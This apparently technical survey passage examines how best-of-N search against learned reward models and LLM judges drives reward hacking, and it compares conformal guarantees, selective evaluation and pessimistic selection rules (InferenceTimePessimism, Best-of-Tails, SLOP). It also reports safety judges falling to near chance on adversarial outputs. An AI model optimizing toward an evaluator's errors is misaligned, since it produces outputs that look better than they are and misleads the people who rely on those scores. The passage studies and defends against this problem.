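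The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, so a 90% bound could hold for 99% of chat replies and 81% of programs. It averages over possible calibration sets too, and a developer has only one. With 19 examples, about one calibration set in 20 gives a "90%" bound that holds less than 77% of the time. With 1,000 examples, about one in 20 gives a bound that holds less than 88% of the time.

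### What selection does to the guarantee

Suppose the system draws 64 candidates and attaches a 95% lower bound to each. If the bounds fail independently, all 64 hold with probability $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, so at least one fails about 96% of the time. If the system picked a candidate at random, its bound would still fail only 5% of the time. But search favors high scores, which overrated candidates tend to have, so the chosen candidate's bound tends to fail more often than that.

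If quality and noise are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting 1.64 from the score gives a lower bound on quality that holds for 95% of random outputs. The best of 64 scores is about 3.3 above average, and half of that excess, 1.66, is noise. The bound therefore fails for the top-scoring output about half the time, ten times the stated rate, even though this evaluator has no systematic errors.

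Choosing the candidate with the highest lower bound doesn't help. It picks the same winner as ranking by predicted score when every candidate has the same margin, and it favors candidates whose margins are too small when the margins differ. Choosing between methods raises a similar problem, since picking the smallest of several valid conformal sets can void the guarantee each one had (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025, *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*). The effect also appears in real drug-discovery data, where *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) found that ordinary conformal intervals were overconfident for the drug–target pairs with the highest predicted binding strength and underconfident for those with the lowest.

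### Three repairs

A *union bound* makes each candidate's bound strict enough that all 64 probably hold at once. For a total error rate of 5%, each bound may fail only 0.05/64, or 0.08%, of the time. This is valid however the candidates depend on each other, but a finite bound requires at least 1,279 calibration examples. The bound also depends on the most extreme errors, so heavy tails make it very loose. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, the margin grows from 2.4 to about 11.

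*Weighted* conformal prediction reuses labels from ordinary outputs but weights each label by how likely search is to return that output. As in the audit, the winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$, so a candidate at rank $u$ for its prompt gets that weight. The developer can find each rank by scoring more unlabeled samples for the same prompt.

The drawback is that a few examples carry most of the weight. A standard measure of how many equally weighted examples would be as informative is the *effective sample size*:

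$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx n\,\frac{\left(\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,du\right)^2}{\int_0^1 N^2 u^{2N-2}\,du} = n\,\frac{2N-1}{N^2}$$

The top integral is 1 and the bottom one is $N^2/(2N-1)$. With 1,000 examples and N = 64, the result is 1,000 × 127/4,096, or about 31. At N = 512 it is about 4.

Weighted conformal prediction also gives weight to the new output and treats its unknown overestimate as possibly infinite, so there is no finite 95% bound if that output has more than 5% of the total weight. With 1,000 labels and N = 64, the calibration set has a total weight of about 1,000. A winner at the very top of its prompt's ranking has a weight of 64, or 6% of the combined total. About 18% of winners would have no finite bound in this case.

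The remaining option is to *calibrate on winners*. The developer runs the whole pipeline on each calibration prompt, including the search, and labels only the output it returns. Those outputs are exchangeable with the ones the system will return later, so ordinary split conformal prediction applies and every label counts fully. A thousand prompts at N = 64 mean generating 64,000 answers but labeling only 1,000. These are the margins for a 95% bound in the normal example:

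| Correction | Margin below the winner's score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | Fails about half the time |
| Union bound | 3.2 | Needs at least 1,279 labels |
| Rank weights | 2.9 or more | 1,000 labels count as about 31 |
| Calibrating on winners | 2.9 | Needs new labels when the pipeline changes |

With a margin of 2.9, an average winner is provably about 0.4 better in quality than an average output, though its true advantage is 1.66.

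Calibrating on winners is usually the best choice when each label takes an expert's time. Its main inconvenience is that winners at N = 64 are not exchangeable with winners at N = 16. If a controller changes N for each prompt, it has to be running when the developer collects the winners. For a fixed N, an audit that has labeled at least N candidates per prompt already contains the winners' labels. The guarantee holds only on average over winners, and the highest-scoring ones can be worse than that average.

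### The same problem in protein design

Biologists faced this problem before language-model developers did. They train a model to predict a protein's fitness, such as its brightness, and use it to design new proteins with high predicted fitness. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call the resulting change in the model's inputs *feedback covariate shift*. The training data determines the model, which determines the next inputs, while the true relation between a protein's sequence and its fitness stays the same.

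To correct for this, they weight each labeled example by the ratio of its probability under the design procedure to its probability under the original sampling. If the same data is used for training and calibration, swapping one example changes the model and therefore the design procedure, so they recompute the weights with each example left out in turn. A frozen evaluator with a separate calibration set doesn't need this recomputation.

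They sampled new proteins with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted fitness. Soft best-of-N approximates this distribution, with $\lambda$ as the inverse temperature. In one experiment they used more than 8 million measured variants of a viral shell protein, setting aside 10,000 for calibration, and tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 7. The 90% prediction sets contained the true fitness close to 90% of the time at every $\lambda$, but they became less informative as $\lambda$ increased. Almost none were infinite up to $\lambda = 4$, but more than 17% were at $\lambda = 7$.

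In another experiment, on red fluorescence, the average prediction kept rising with $\lambda$. Beyond $\lambda = 2$, however, the lower end of the interval was less and less likely to exceed the true brightness of an existing parent protein. Fannjiang and colleagues suggest using such curves to choose how hard to optimize. The curves show where stronger optimization stops producing outputs that the data support, which may be well before true fitness starts to fall.

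*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule for setting the pressure. It limits how much more likely any output can become than it was under a trusted model. For best-of-N, that ratio is at most N. The method starts at the lowest limit and raises it only while every limit so far has passed, with an extra allowance for the small sample. Estimating the risk at each limit and taking the highest one that looks safe would favor limits whose risk the data happens to underestimate. The guarantee covers average risk, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for one that holds with high probability.

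### Intervals around a judge's rating

Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, built conformal intervals for judges that rate texts from 1 to 5. They compared nine methods, aiming for 90% coverage and calibrating on a random half of each dataset. When GPT-4o mini rated the factual consistency of summaries, one method produced informative intervals, which contained the human rating 91% of the time and had an average width of 0.69 points. For coherence, the same method's intervals averaged 2.62 points out of a possible 4. For solutions to grade-school math problems, a method with coverage well above 90% produced intervals that averaged 3.53 points, wide enough to rule out almost no ratings.

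Another method gave intervals 1.98 points wide on the math solutions, but they contained the human rating only 79% of the time. Random halves of one dataset are exchangeable, so a correctly applied conformal method should average at least 90% coverage. The shortfall presumably comes from the implementation.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges. The method averages their endpoints, giving more weight to judges that have agreed with the others in the past, then uses a further 10% of the data to widen or narrow the averaged interval until it reaches the target coverage. Because this last step uses human ratings, it also widens the interval for errors that all three judges share, which don't show up as disagreement. However, every output gets the same adjustment, so it doesn't identify which answers the judges overrate.

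### Accepting some verdicts and declining others

A system often only needs to decide whether to rely on the judge. *Selective evaluation* accepts a verdict if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. The aim is to guarantee a maximum error rate among accepted verdicts.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had judges choose the better of two responses. They estimated a judge's confidence by prompting it five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the probabilities. They then tested confidence thresholds on 500 labeled pairs, starting with the strictest and stopping when they could no longer rule out an error rate above the target. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence takes at least 22 accepted verdicts without a mistake, because a judge that errs 10% of the time gets 22 in a row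 right just under 10% of the time.

On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human raters, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. A GPT-4 threshold chosen only because it appeared to meet the target on the calibration data accepted about as many pairs but met the target in 47.5% of splits.

When a weak judge abstains, the system passes the pair to a stronger one. This saves money, but it improves the verdicts only if the stronger judge is right where the weaker one was unsure. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that small decision models and language-model judges err on the same items, which limits how much escalation can improve the verdicts.

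*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) estimates confidence with less computation by showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders. If the judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%, and the system treats the verdict as uncertain. The system uses the most lenient threshold at which the number of errors among accepted calibration verdicts is at most $\alpha$ times the number accepted, minus 1. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that allows 9 errors among 100 accepted verdicts. The observed error rates averaged 9.7% to 9.9%.

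The theorem behind SCOPE is too strong as stated. Suppose the confidence score is unrelated to correctness and the judge is wrong 20% of the time. There is still about an 11% chance that the ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right, in which case the rule sets a threshold. The verdicts it then accepts are wrong 20% of the time, twice the limit. The usual proof for such rules requires each example's loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes, which isn't true here. The problem is evidently small with an informative confidence score and 1,000 calibration pairs, but developers with weak signals or few labels shouldn't rely on the theorem.

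In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge decides whether a single answer to a factual question is correct. If it is unsure, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still unsure, it abstains. Each attempt has its own threshold. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main method searches many pairs on the calibration data and keeps the one that accepts the most answers, which creates another winner's curse. Only a stricter variant, which corrects for the number of pairs, has the full guarantee.

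*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to best-of-N, with 5, 10 or 20 candidates per prompt. Its method first uses conformal prediction to choose how long a shortlist must be to include the human favorite 90% of the time. It then picks one response from the shortlist if the judge prefers it by a large enough margin. With a 90% guarantee at each stage, the combined guarantee is 81%, also assuming that the shortlist is no less reliable when the margin is large. In the paper's experiments, applying the approach of Jung and colleagues directly met its target in 82% of splits with 5 candidates but only 50% with 20, while the two-stage method stayed above 90%.

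These success rates need checking. For Llama-3-8B on chat data, the direct method's agreement averaged 74% across splits with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet it reportedly exceeded the 81% target in 47.6% of them. With that mean and standard deviation, any distribution can exceed the target at most about 13% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to confidence no longer rising steadily with accuracy, which is doubtful because testing thresholds in a fixed order is valid without that condition. Its absence should make the method abstain more often, but the guarantee should still hold.

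### Agreement with raters and true quality

These guarantees differ in what they count as a correct verdict:

| System | Correct means | Target | Left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval scores, Sheng and colleagues | Interval contains the human rating | 90%, on average | Nothing, but some intervals are very wide |
| Multi-judge intervals, Liu | Interval contains the human rating | 90%, on average | Nothing, but some intervals are very wide |
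| Trust or Escalate, Jung and colleagues | Matches the human preference | 90% for summaries, 85% for chats | 44% of summaries, 37% of chats |
| SCOPE, Badshah and colleagues | Matches the human preference | 90%, on average | Less than with simpler rules, which accept as little as 1/2.4 as many |
| Retrieve or abstain, Badshah and colleagues | Matches the reference answer | 80% | About 55% before the web search, on one trivia dataset |
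| Localize then decide, Li and colleagues | Picks the human favorite of 10 | 81% | 28–36% with the strongest judge |

Only the retrieval system's guarantee covers factual correctness, and one of its three ways of labeling answers relies on another language model. The other guarantees cover agreement with people. If a judge agrees with raters on 90% of accepted pairs, and the raters are right on 80% of those pairs, the judge could be right on as few as 70%. The gap between agreement and correctness may be wider for outputs selected by a search, because they may exploit biases that the judge shares with the raters. *CS-WCP* (2026), which adapts conformal sets to changing mixes of judge traffic, warns that coverage doesn't establish that a judge is unbiased or accurate.

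Human labels also affect when a judge abstains. In Jung and colleagues' chat data, people agreed with each other less on the pairs the system declined to judge (0.82 on average) than on those it accepted (0.90). Abstaining on such pairs is sensible for an evaluation service, but a search controller using the same signal would reduce search mostly on matters of taste, where a wrong choice does little harm.

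### Certificates under search

None of the six systems was tested on outputs optimized against its judge. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chat models and tested on responses from others, and the guarantee held in more than 90% of splits. This is evidence that the guarantee can carry over to new models, but those models weren't searching for responses the judge would favor. Li and colleagues calibrate on the judge's own choices among up to 20 candidates, which covers mild selection but not selection from N = 64 candidates.

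A guarantee for random outputs doesn't carry over to best-of-N. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of random outputs, in the worst case those are also the outputs it scores highest, and one of them wins 96% of the time at N = 64.

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) measured the effect with small verifiers that predict whether a math solution is correct. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters generated the solutions, which were checked against the GSM8K answer key. Balaji set thresholds using ordinary solutions and then let the verifier choose the best of 32. In three of the four combinations of model and verifier that issued certificates, the error rate among accepted solutions rose to between 1.12 and 1.52 times the target. The guarantee clearly failed for the outputs a user would receive, though the error rates were far from the worst case.

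Such guarantees are usually reported as an average over calibration sets, which hid the problem. The average failure rate stayed below the permitted 10% because the procedure often found no acceptable threshold, and a system that accepts nothing can't fail. In one of Balaji's simulations, the procedure issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong, so the overall failure rate was only about 0.3%. If a procedure may fail for a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets and issues a certificate for a fraction $P$, then up to $\delta / P$ of its certificates can be wrong. Developers should therefore check how often a procedure issues a certificate as well as how often it fails.

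Having few labels makes this worse. With 20 candidate thresholds, Balaji's standard procedure needs at least 51 accepted solutions, all correct, to certify an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. If 5% of the accepted solutions are wrong, it needs about 195. The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems, roughly what a team might grade by hand. When the target was three-quarters of the model's ordinary error rate, 15 of the 21 model-verifier pairs produced a certificate at most 10% of the time.

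Recalibrating on winners corrects the stated error rate, but if the judge's scores no longer separate good outputs from bad ones, it can't make them do so again. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges that decide whether a model has given a harmful response, including on outputs from adversarial attacks. Judges with high validation scores fell to near chance, and moving the threshold didn't help. A properly recalibrated system would then abstain on almost everything, so its fallback would determine most of its output.

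## Turning a reliability signal into weaker selection

A reliability signal is useful only if a controller acts on it. When a system draws all its candidates at once and returns one, the controller can subtract a penalty from each score, choose less greedily among the candidates, or limit how much more likely selection makes any output.

### Penalties and temperatures

Suppose three candidates score 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, and an ensemble or a distance measure gives them uncertainties of 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The penalized score of candidate $y$ is $\hat r(y) - \lambda u(y)$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $u$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. Each of these three weights gives a different winner:

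| Penalty weight λ | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2.40** | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | **1.80** | 1.55 |
| 2 | −0.60 | 1.20 | **1.40** |

A wins for weights below 0.36, B for weights between 0.36 and 1.33, and C above that. Developers who have run an audit can choose the weight $\lambda$ without new labels. They rank the labeled candidates by penalized score for several values of $\lambda$ and compare the best-of-N results.

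The penalty changes the score that the system maximizes, but not how strongly it selects. The system still returns the highest-scoring of N candidates, so a larger N favors outputs that the evaluator overrates and the uncertainty estimate misses. Suppose the evaluator badly overrates 1% of outputs, and one of them wins whenever any are among the candidates. At N = 64, such an output wins 47% of the time. A penalty that rules out nine in ten of these outputs lowers the figure to 6%, but it returns to 47% at N = 640. The penalty therefore allows a search ten times larger at the same risk, but a large enough search will still cross the hacking threshold.

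A penalty also has no effect if the candidates are all equally uncertain, but raising the temperature of soft best-of-N can still weaken selection. A simple controller could set the temperature to the candidates' average uncertainty. With the same three scores, the top candidate would win 98% of the time if every uncertainty were 0.1, and 43% of the time if every uncertainty were 1.5. A system can also combine the two methods by applying soft best-of-N to penalized scores.

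The argument for choosing at random among candidates is that it limits the damage when the evaluator has made large errors and nobody knows which outputs they affect. Random choice does sacrifice some expected quality if a higher score means a better output on average, even slightly, because the top candidate is then the best choice.

### How much damage a given error can do

Huang and colleagues worked this out for evaluators with a known average squared error $\varepsilon^2$ over the base model's responses to a prompt. Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which selection makes output $y$ more likely than it was under the base model $\pi_0$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average overestimate among the selected outputs is at most

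$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[w(y)^2\right]}$$

For best-of-N, the square root is $N/\sqrt{2N-1}$, or roughly $\sqrt{N/2}$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the average overestimate can't exceed 0.21 at N = 8 or 0.57 at N = 64. At N = 512 the limit is uninformative because it is above 1, the largest possible overestimate. Real evaluators can come close to these limits. An evaluator that scores 99% of outputs correctly, but gives the other 1% a score of 1 when they deserve 0, has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and an average overestimate of 0.47 at N = 64.

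The same average of squared weights also measures how hard the task is. Huang and colleagues compare a method with an ideal system, and they call that system's average its *coverage coefficient*, $C$. Suppose the ideal system returns only right answers, in the same proportions as the base model produces them. If the base model is right 5% of the time, the ideal system is 20 times as likely to return each right answer, and $C$ is 20.

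No method can always get close to the ideal system. For any way of choosing among samples, there is provably some problem with error $\varepsilon$ and coverage $C$ where the method falls short by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.11. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the evaluator's scores don't contain the missing information.

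Best-of-N does worse than this minimum requires. With rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as N grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good output. The second grows because the search finds more of the evaluator's errors. Balancing the two gives a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, and Huang and colleagues construct problems where no N does better. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times $\varepsilon$. A developer can't raise N to find better candidates without also increasing the optimization pressure.

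### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues' alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, uses separate settings for the two jobs. It aims for the distribution with the highest average score minus $\beta$ times the *chi-squared divergence* from the base model, which is half of $\mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1$. The method therefore directly penalizes the quantity that multiplies the evaluator's error. The best weights are

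$$w(y) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\hat r(y) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the weights average 1. Outputs below the cutoff are never chosen, and above it the weight rises in a straight line, whereas in soft best-of-N it rises exponentially. If a pool consists of three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their chances are:

| β | Cutoff | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
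| 0.1 | 0.60 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 53% | 33% | 13% |

The algorithm needs only samples and scores:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Sort the scores and find the cutoff at which the weights average 1.
3. Go through the candidates one at a time, accepting each with probability $(\hat r - c)/(R - c)$, where $R$ is the highest possible score. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $R = 1$, this accepts the candidate that scores 0.9 with probability 82% and the one that scores 0.6 with probability 27%.
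4. Return the first candidate accepted. If there is none, return an ordinary sample.

The proof assumes a fresh batch of candidates in step 3. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch and returned the best-of-N winner when the algorithm accepted no candidate.

As N grows, best-of-N moves further and further into the tail of the scores. InferenceTimePessimism doesn't, because $\beta$ fixes the distribution it aims for. More samples only make the cutoff more accurate and an acceptance more likely, and no output becomes more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the base model. Once N is large enough, roughly a multiple of $R/\beta$, the shortfall is at most a constant times

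$$\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

N no longer appears. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms equal to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, which matches the unavoidable shortfall up to a constant. Exponential weights can't achieve this guarantee at any temperature. Sampling from them by the same accept-or-reject method can also take about $e^{R/\beta}$ samples. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 22,000 samples, while the linear weights need a modest multiple of 10.

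According to a footnote in the paper, performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out above the guaranteed level, though it can't fall below that level. The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 20$, its three terms add up to 1.3, which is more than the whole range of rewards.

A reliability signal could help set $\beta$ for each prompt. Under the formula, $\beta$ should be twice as large on one prompt as on another with the same coverage if the evaluator's typical error is twice as large. Huang and colleagues didn't estimate the error for each prompt, and instead reported results for the best $\beta$. The cutoff adjusts to each prompt's scores, but those scores can look ordinary even when the evaluator is wrong.

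In the experiments, four small open models answered math and science questions, with about 20,000 responses per prompt and four reward models to choose among them. The results for Mistral-7B are typical. The numbers are percentage changes in accuracy relative to a single random answer, and both methods could use up to 8,192 samples:

| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
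|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | **+4** | −12 | **+10** | −20 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | **+25** | +22 | +46 | **+47** |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +57 | **+58** | +130 | **+133** |
| ArmoRM (8B) | +53 | **+64** | +91 | **+102** |

Pessimism prevents the damage from the worst reward model but gives up some of the benefit of the best one. The comparison is biased toward pessimism because it uses the best $\beta$ for pessimism but a fixed, very large N for best-of-N. Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a well-chosen N did about as well as pessimism.

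The theory predicts this for tasks where answers are simply right or wrong. For these tasks, the ideal system makes every right answer more likely by the same factor, so a well-chosen N is nearly optimal. Pessimism should have a clearer advantage when answers vary in quality by degree. The only test on such tasks used 128 chat prompts, and its results were too noisy to show which method was better.

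### The defense of best-of-N

ArmoRM also shows that pessimism can be too cautious. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem where ArmoRM's highest score for a right answer was above its highest score for any wrong one, so a large enough best-of-N search always succeeds. They acknowledge that their method may be too conservative with such an evaluator. The method behaves like best-of-N when $\beta$ is very small, so testing a wider range of $\beta$ would presumably have closed the gap with best-of-N. But choosing a $\beta$ that small requires knowing that the evaluator is good.

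Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the theoretical case against best-of-N depends on how success is measured. (Block also co-wrote the InferenceTimePessimism paper.) They replace average true reward with the *win rate*, the chance that the selected output is better than a random output from the base model, with ties counting half. They also replace squared error with *pairwise error*, which is roughly how often the evaluator and the true reward disagree about which of two random outputs is better. Multiplying every score by 10 changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the output that best-of-N selects.

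With these measures, they prove that best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if N is well chosen. The main step in the proof is that best-of-N makes no output more than N times as likely, so it can raise the rate of disagreement by at most a factor of N. The guarantee is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator is accurate enough. To keep the bound on disagreement below 0.5 at N = 64, the evaluator must misorder no more than 0.8% of pairs.

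The guarantee is also weak on right-or-wrong tasks, because pairwise error counts half a mistake whenever two equally good outputs get different scores. At least half of all random pairs on these tasks are equally good, so an evaluator with continuous scores has a pairwise error of at least 0.25, even if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The guarantee is then useless beyond a handful of samples. Sriraman and Block say that it recovers the earlier result for right-or-wrong rewards, but that would require the evaluator to give equally good outputs the same score.

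Win rate is a sensible measure for chat, where people often compare two replies, but a poor one when a few outputs could do serious harm, because it counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward. Their defense therefore holds when quality comes in degrees, the evaluator is very accurate, N is well chosen, and the user cares how often the output is better but not by how much.

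They agree that too large an N still leads to reward hacking, and propose drawing N candidates, keeping the $N/M$ with the highest scores, and returning one of those at random. With $M = 16$, the system chooses from the top 4 of 64 candidates or the top 64 of 1,024. No output becomes more than about $M$ times as likely as it was before selection, however large N is. They prove that this method is also nearly optimal for win rate, and that InferenceTimePessimism can do much worse on specially constructed problems.

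They expect the rule to perform about as well as best-of-N, but it can do better. Take again the evaluator that ranks outputs perfectly up to the 95th percentile and badly overrates the top 5%. These are the best results each rule can achieve, when applied to ranks:

| Rule | Best setting | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N = 5 | 0.66 |
| Linear weights | No weight below the 55th percentile | 0.69 |
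| Random choice from the top | Top quarter | 0.72 |

Best-of-5 avoids most of the overrated outputs by drawing few samples, so it sometimes has only poor candidates to choose from. Choosing at random from the top quarter avoids most overrated outputs by giving the highest-scoring candidates no extra weight. This needs more samples, but choosing from the top 16 of 64 already gives 0.71, compared with 0.23 for best-of-64. The example favors this rule because the defect covers a small, sharply defined group of outputs. With a perfect evaluator, choosing from the top 16 of 64 would give 0.87, compared with 0.98 for best-of-64.

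### Best-of-Tails

Since caution helps with some evaluators and hurts with others, it would be useful to choose the amount of caution for each prompt. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, do this using only the scores:

1. Draw N candidates, score them, and divide by the highest possible score so that every score $r$ lies between 0 and 1.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and take the top $K = \sqrt N$. Measure how closely they crowd toward 1, using a formula known as the *Hill estimator*:

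$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}$$

3. Convert this into a number between 1 and 2, where the pivot $\kappa_0$ is the median of $\hat\kappa$ over many prompts:

$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

4. Choose a candidate at random, with probability proportional to

$$\left(1 + (\alpha - 1)\,\frac{r}{T}\right)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weights become exponential and the method becomes soft best-of-N with temperature $T$. At $\alpha = 2$ they are linear. For three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a temperature of 0.1, the chances are:

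| α | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 2 | 48% | 33% | 19% |

For example, suppose $N$ is 9, so $K$ is 3, and the pivot is 0.1. If the top four scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, $\hat\kappa$ is 1.39 and $\alpha$ is 1.93. If they are 0.62, 0.61, 0.605 and 0.60, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.03 and $\alpha$ is 1.23.

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH, college-level multiple-choice questions and a set of open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024. As N grew, best-of-N and soft best-of-N often lost true reward, and their version of InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided both problems. It beat every alternative when Gemma-RM selected Mistral-7B's answers on MATH, did about as well as best-of-N in one multiple-choice setting, and settled close to InferenceTimePessimism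 in one GSM8K setting.

The paper's pessimistic version leaves out the cutoff in Huang and colleagues' rule. With scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and a setting of 0.1, the original rule gives the top candidate all the weight, while the paper's version gives it 48%. Without the cutoff, the top candidate can never get more than 50%, however low the temperature. If the experiments used the rule as written in the paper, it is no surprise that pessimism stopped improving early, and the comparison doesn't show that the original rule would too.

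The experiments also don't establish that the gains come from adapting $\alpha$ to each prompt. Hsu and colleagues compared their method with the two extremes, but not with a fixed $\alpha$ of, say, 1.5. That moderate amount of caution might have done just as well. Giving each prompt the $\hat\kappa$ of a different, randomly chosen prompt would test this, because it keeps the same mix of $\alpha$ values but removes any information they carry about the prompt.

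### Can scores alone reveal an unreliable evaluator?

Hsu and colleagues describe prompts with a large $\hat\kappa$ as "heavy-tailed", meaning that many outputs score close to the maximum. For evaluator errors, by contrast, a heavy-tailed distribution is one that produces occasional scores far above the rest. In the model behind Best-of-Tails, 79% of outputs score within 0.1 of the maximum when $\kappa$ is 10, but only one in ten billion does when $\kappa$ is 0.1. An easy question with hundreds of excellent answers can therefore have a heavy tail even if the evaluator is flawless.

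Hsu and colleagues' theoretical argument for caution on such prompts contains a mistake. They calculate how much exponential weights can magnify the evaluator's error with an approximation that keeps only the first and second powers of each score's distance from the maximum. When most scores are near the maximum, the average cubed distance is still about a third of the average distance, which is too large to drop at low temperatures. For $\kappa = 100$ and a temperature of 0.1, their formula gives a factor of 1.25, but the exact value is 1.01. With the corrected value, their own bound favors exponential weights on heavy-tailed prompts at this temperature, unless the evaluator's typical error is more than about half the score range. The case for Best-of-Tails therefore has to come from the experiments.

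Any rule that uses only the scores must treat two prompts alike if their lists of scores are the same, even if the evaluator ranks the answers correctly for one and backwards for the other. In Hsu and colleagues' analysis, the size of the evaluator's error is a separate quantity that $\hat\kappa$ doesn't estimate. At best, $\hat\kappa$ indicates how much harm an error of a given size could do.

The shape of the scores could still be a useful warning if it correlated with errors on a particular task. The spread of the top scores did worse than chance in the audit by Gui and colleagues, although that wasn't a controlled comparison with Best-of-Tails. A developer can use audit labels to check $\hat\kappa$ by computing it for every prompt and testing whether searching harder helps less on prompts where it is high.

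Even if the check succeeds, the Hill estimator has two practical problems. Hsu and colleagues warn that it is noisy below about 50 samples. Its standard error is roughly $\hat\kappa/\sqrt K$, or 38% of the estimate at N = 50 and 18% at N = 1,024. The estimate also depends on what the developer takes to be the highest possible score, and many reward models don't have one. Suppose an evaluator whose scores never exceed 0.63 gives scores of 0.62, 0.61, 0.605 and 0.60. Dividing these by 0.63, so that the maximum becomes 1, raises $\hat\kappa$ from 0.03 to 0.56 and, with the same pivot, $\alpha$ from 1.23 to 1.85. This makes the controller much more cautious, even though the evaluator is no less reliable.

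### SLOP

A rule that uses more than the scores has a better chance of telling those two prompts apart. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the evaluator with the probabilities that one or more language models assign to each candidate. The name stands for *sharpened logarithmic opinion pool*. With one base model and one evaluator, the method picks candidate $y$ with probability proportional to

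$$\exp\big((a - 1)\ln \pi_0(y) + b\,\hat r(y)\big)$$

If $a$ is above 1, the rule favors outputs that are likely under the base model, which amounts to penalizing the score for uncertainty, with improbability as the measure of uncertainty. If $a$ is 1, the rule is soft best-of-N with temperature $1/b$. The weight $b$ can also be negative, which makes a reliably wrong evaluator useful.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues tuned the weights step by step on 200 prompts with known answers to raise the average true reward of the selected candidates. They then kept the weights fixed for the whole task, so SLOP distinguishes between candidates but doesn't detect when an evaluator has become unreliable on a particular prompt.

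One experiment used multiple-choice science questions and an artificial evaluator with adjustable accuracy. The language model alone was right 63.4% of the time when sampling and 66.1% when always giving its most likely answer. As the evaluator's accuracy fell, SLOP gave it less weight and moved back toward the model's own answers. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, the fitted $b$ became negative and performance improved again. This shows that the calibration works, but not that SLOP resists reward hacking in a large search, because each question had at most five possible answers.

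In the other experiment, four small language models scored each other's solutions to GSM8K problems by how likely they found them, with no reward model at all. Accuracy is averaged over searches with 20 to 200 candidates:

| Model that wrote the solutions | One sample | Best single-score best-of-N | SLOP, top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | **62.8%** |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | **66.0%** |
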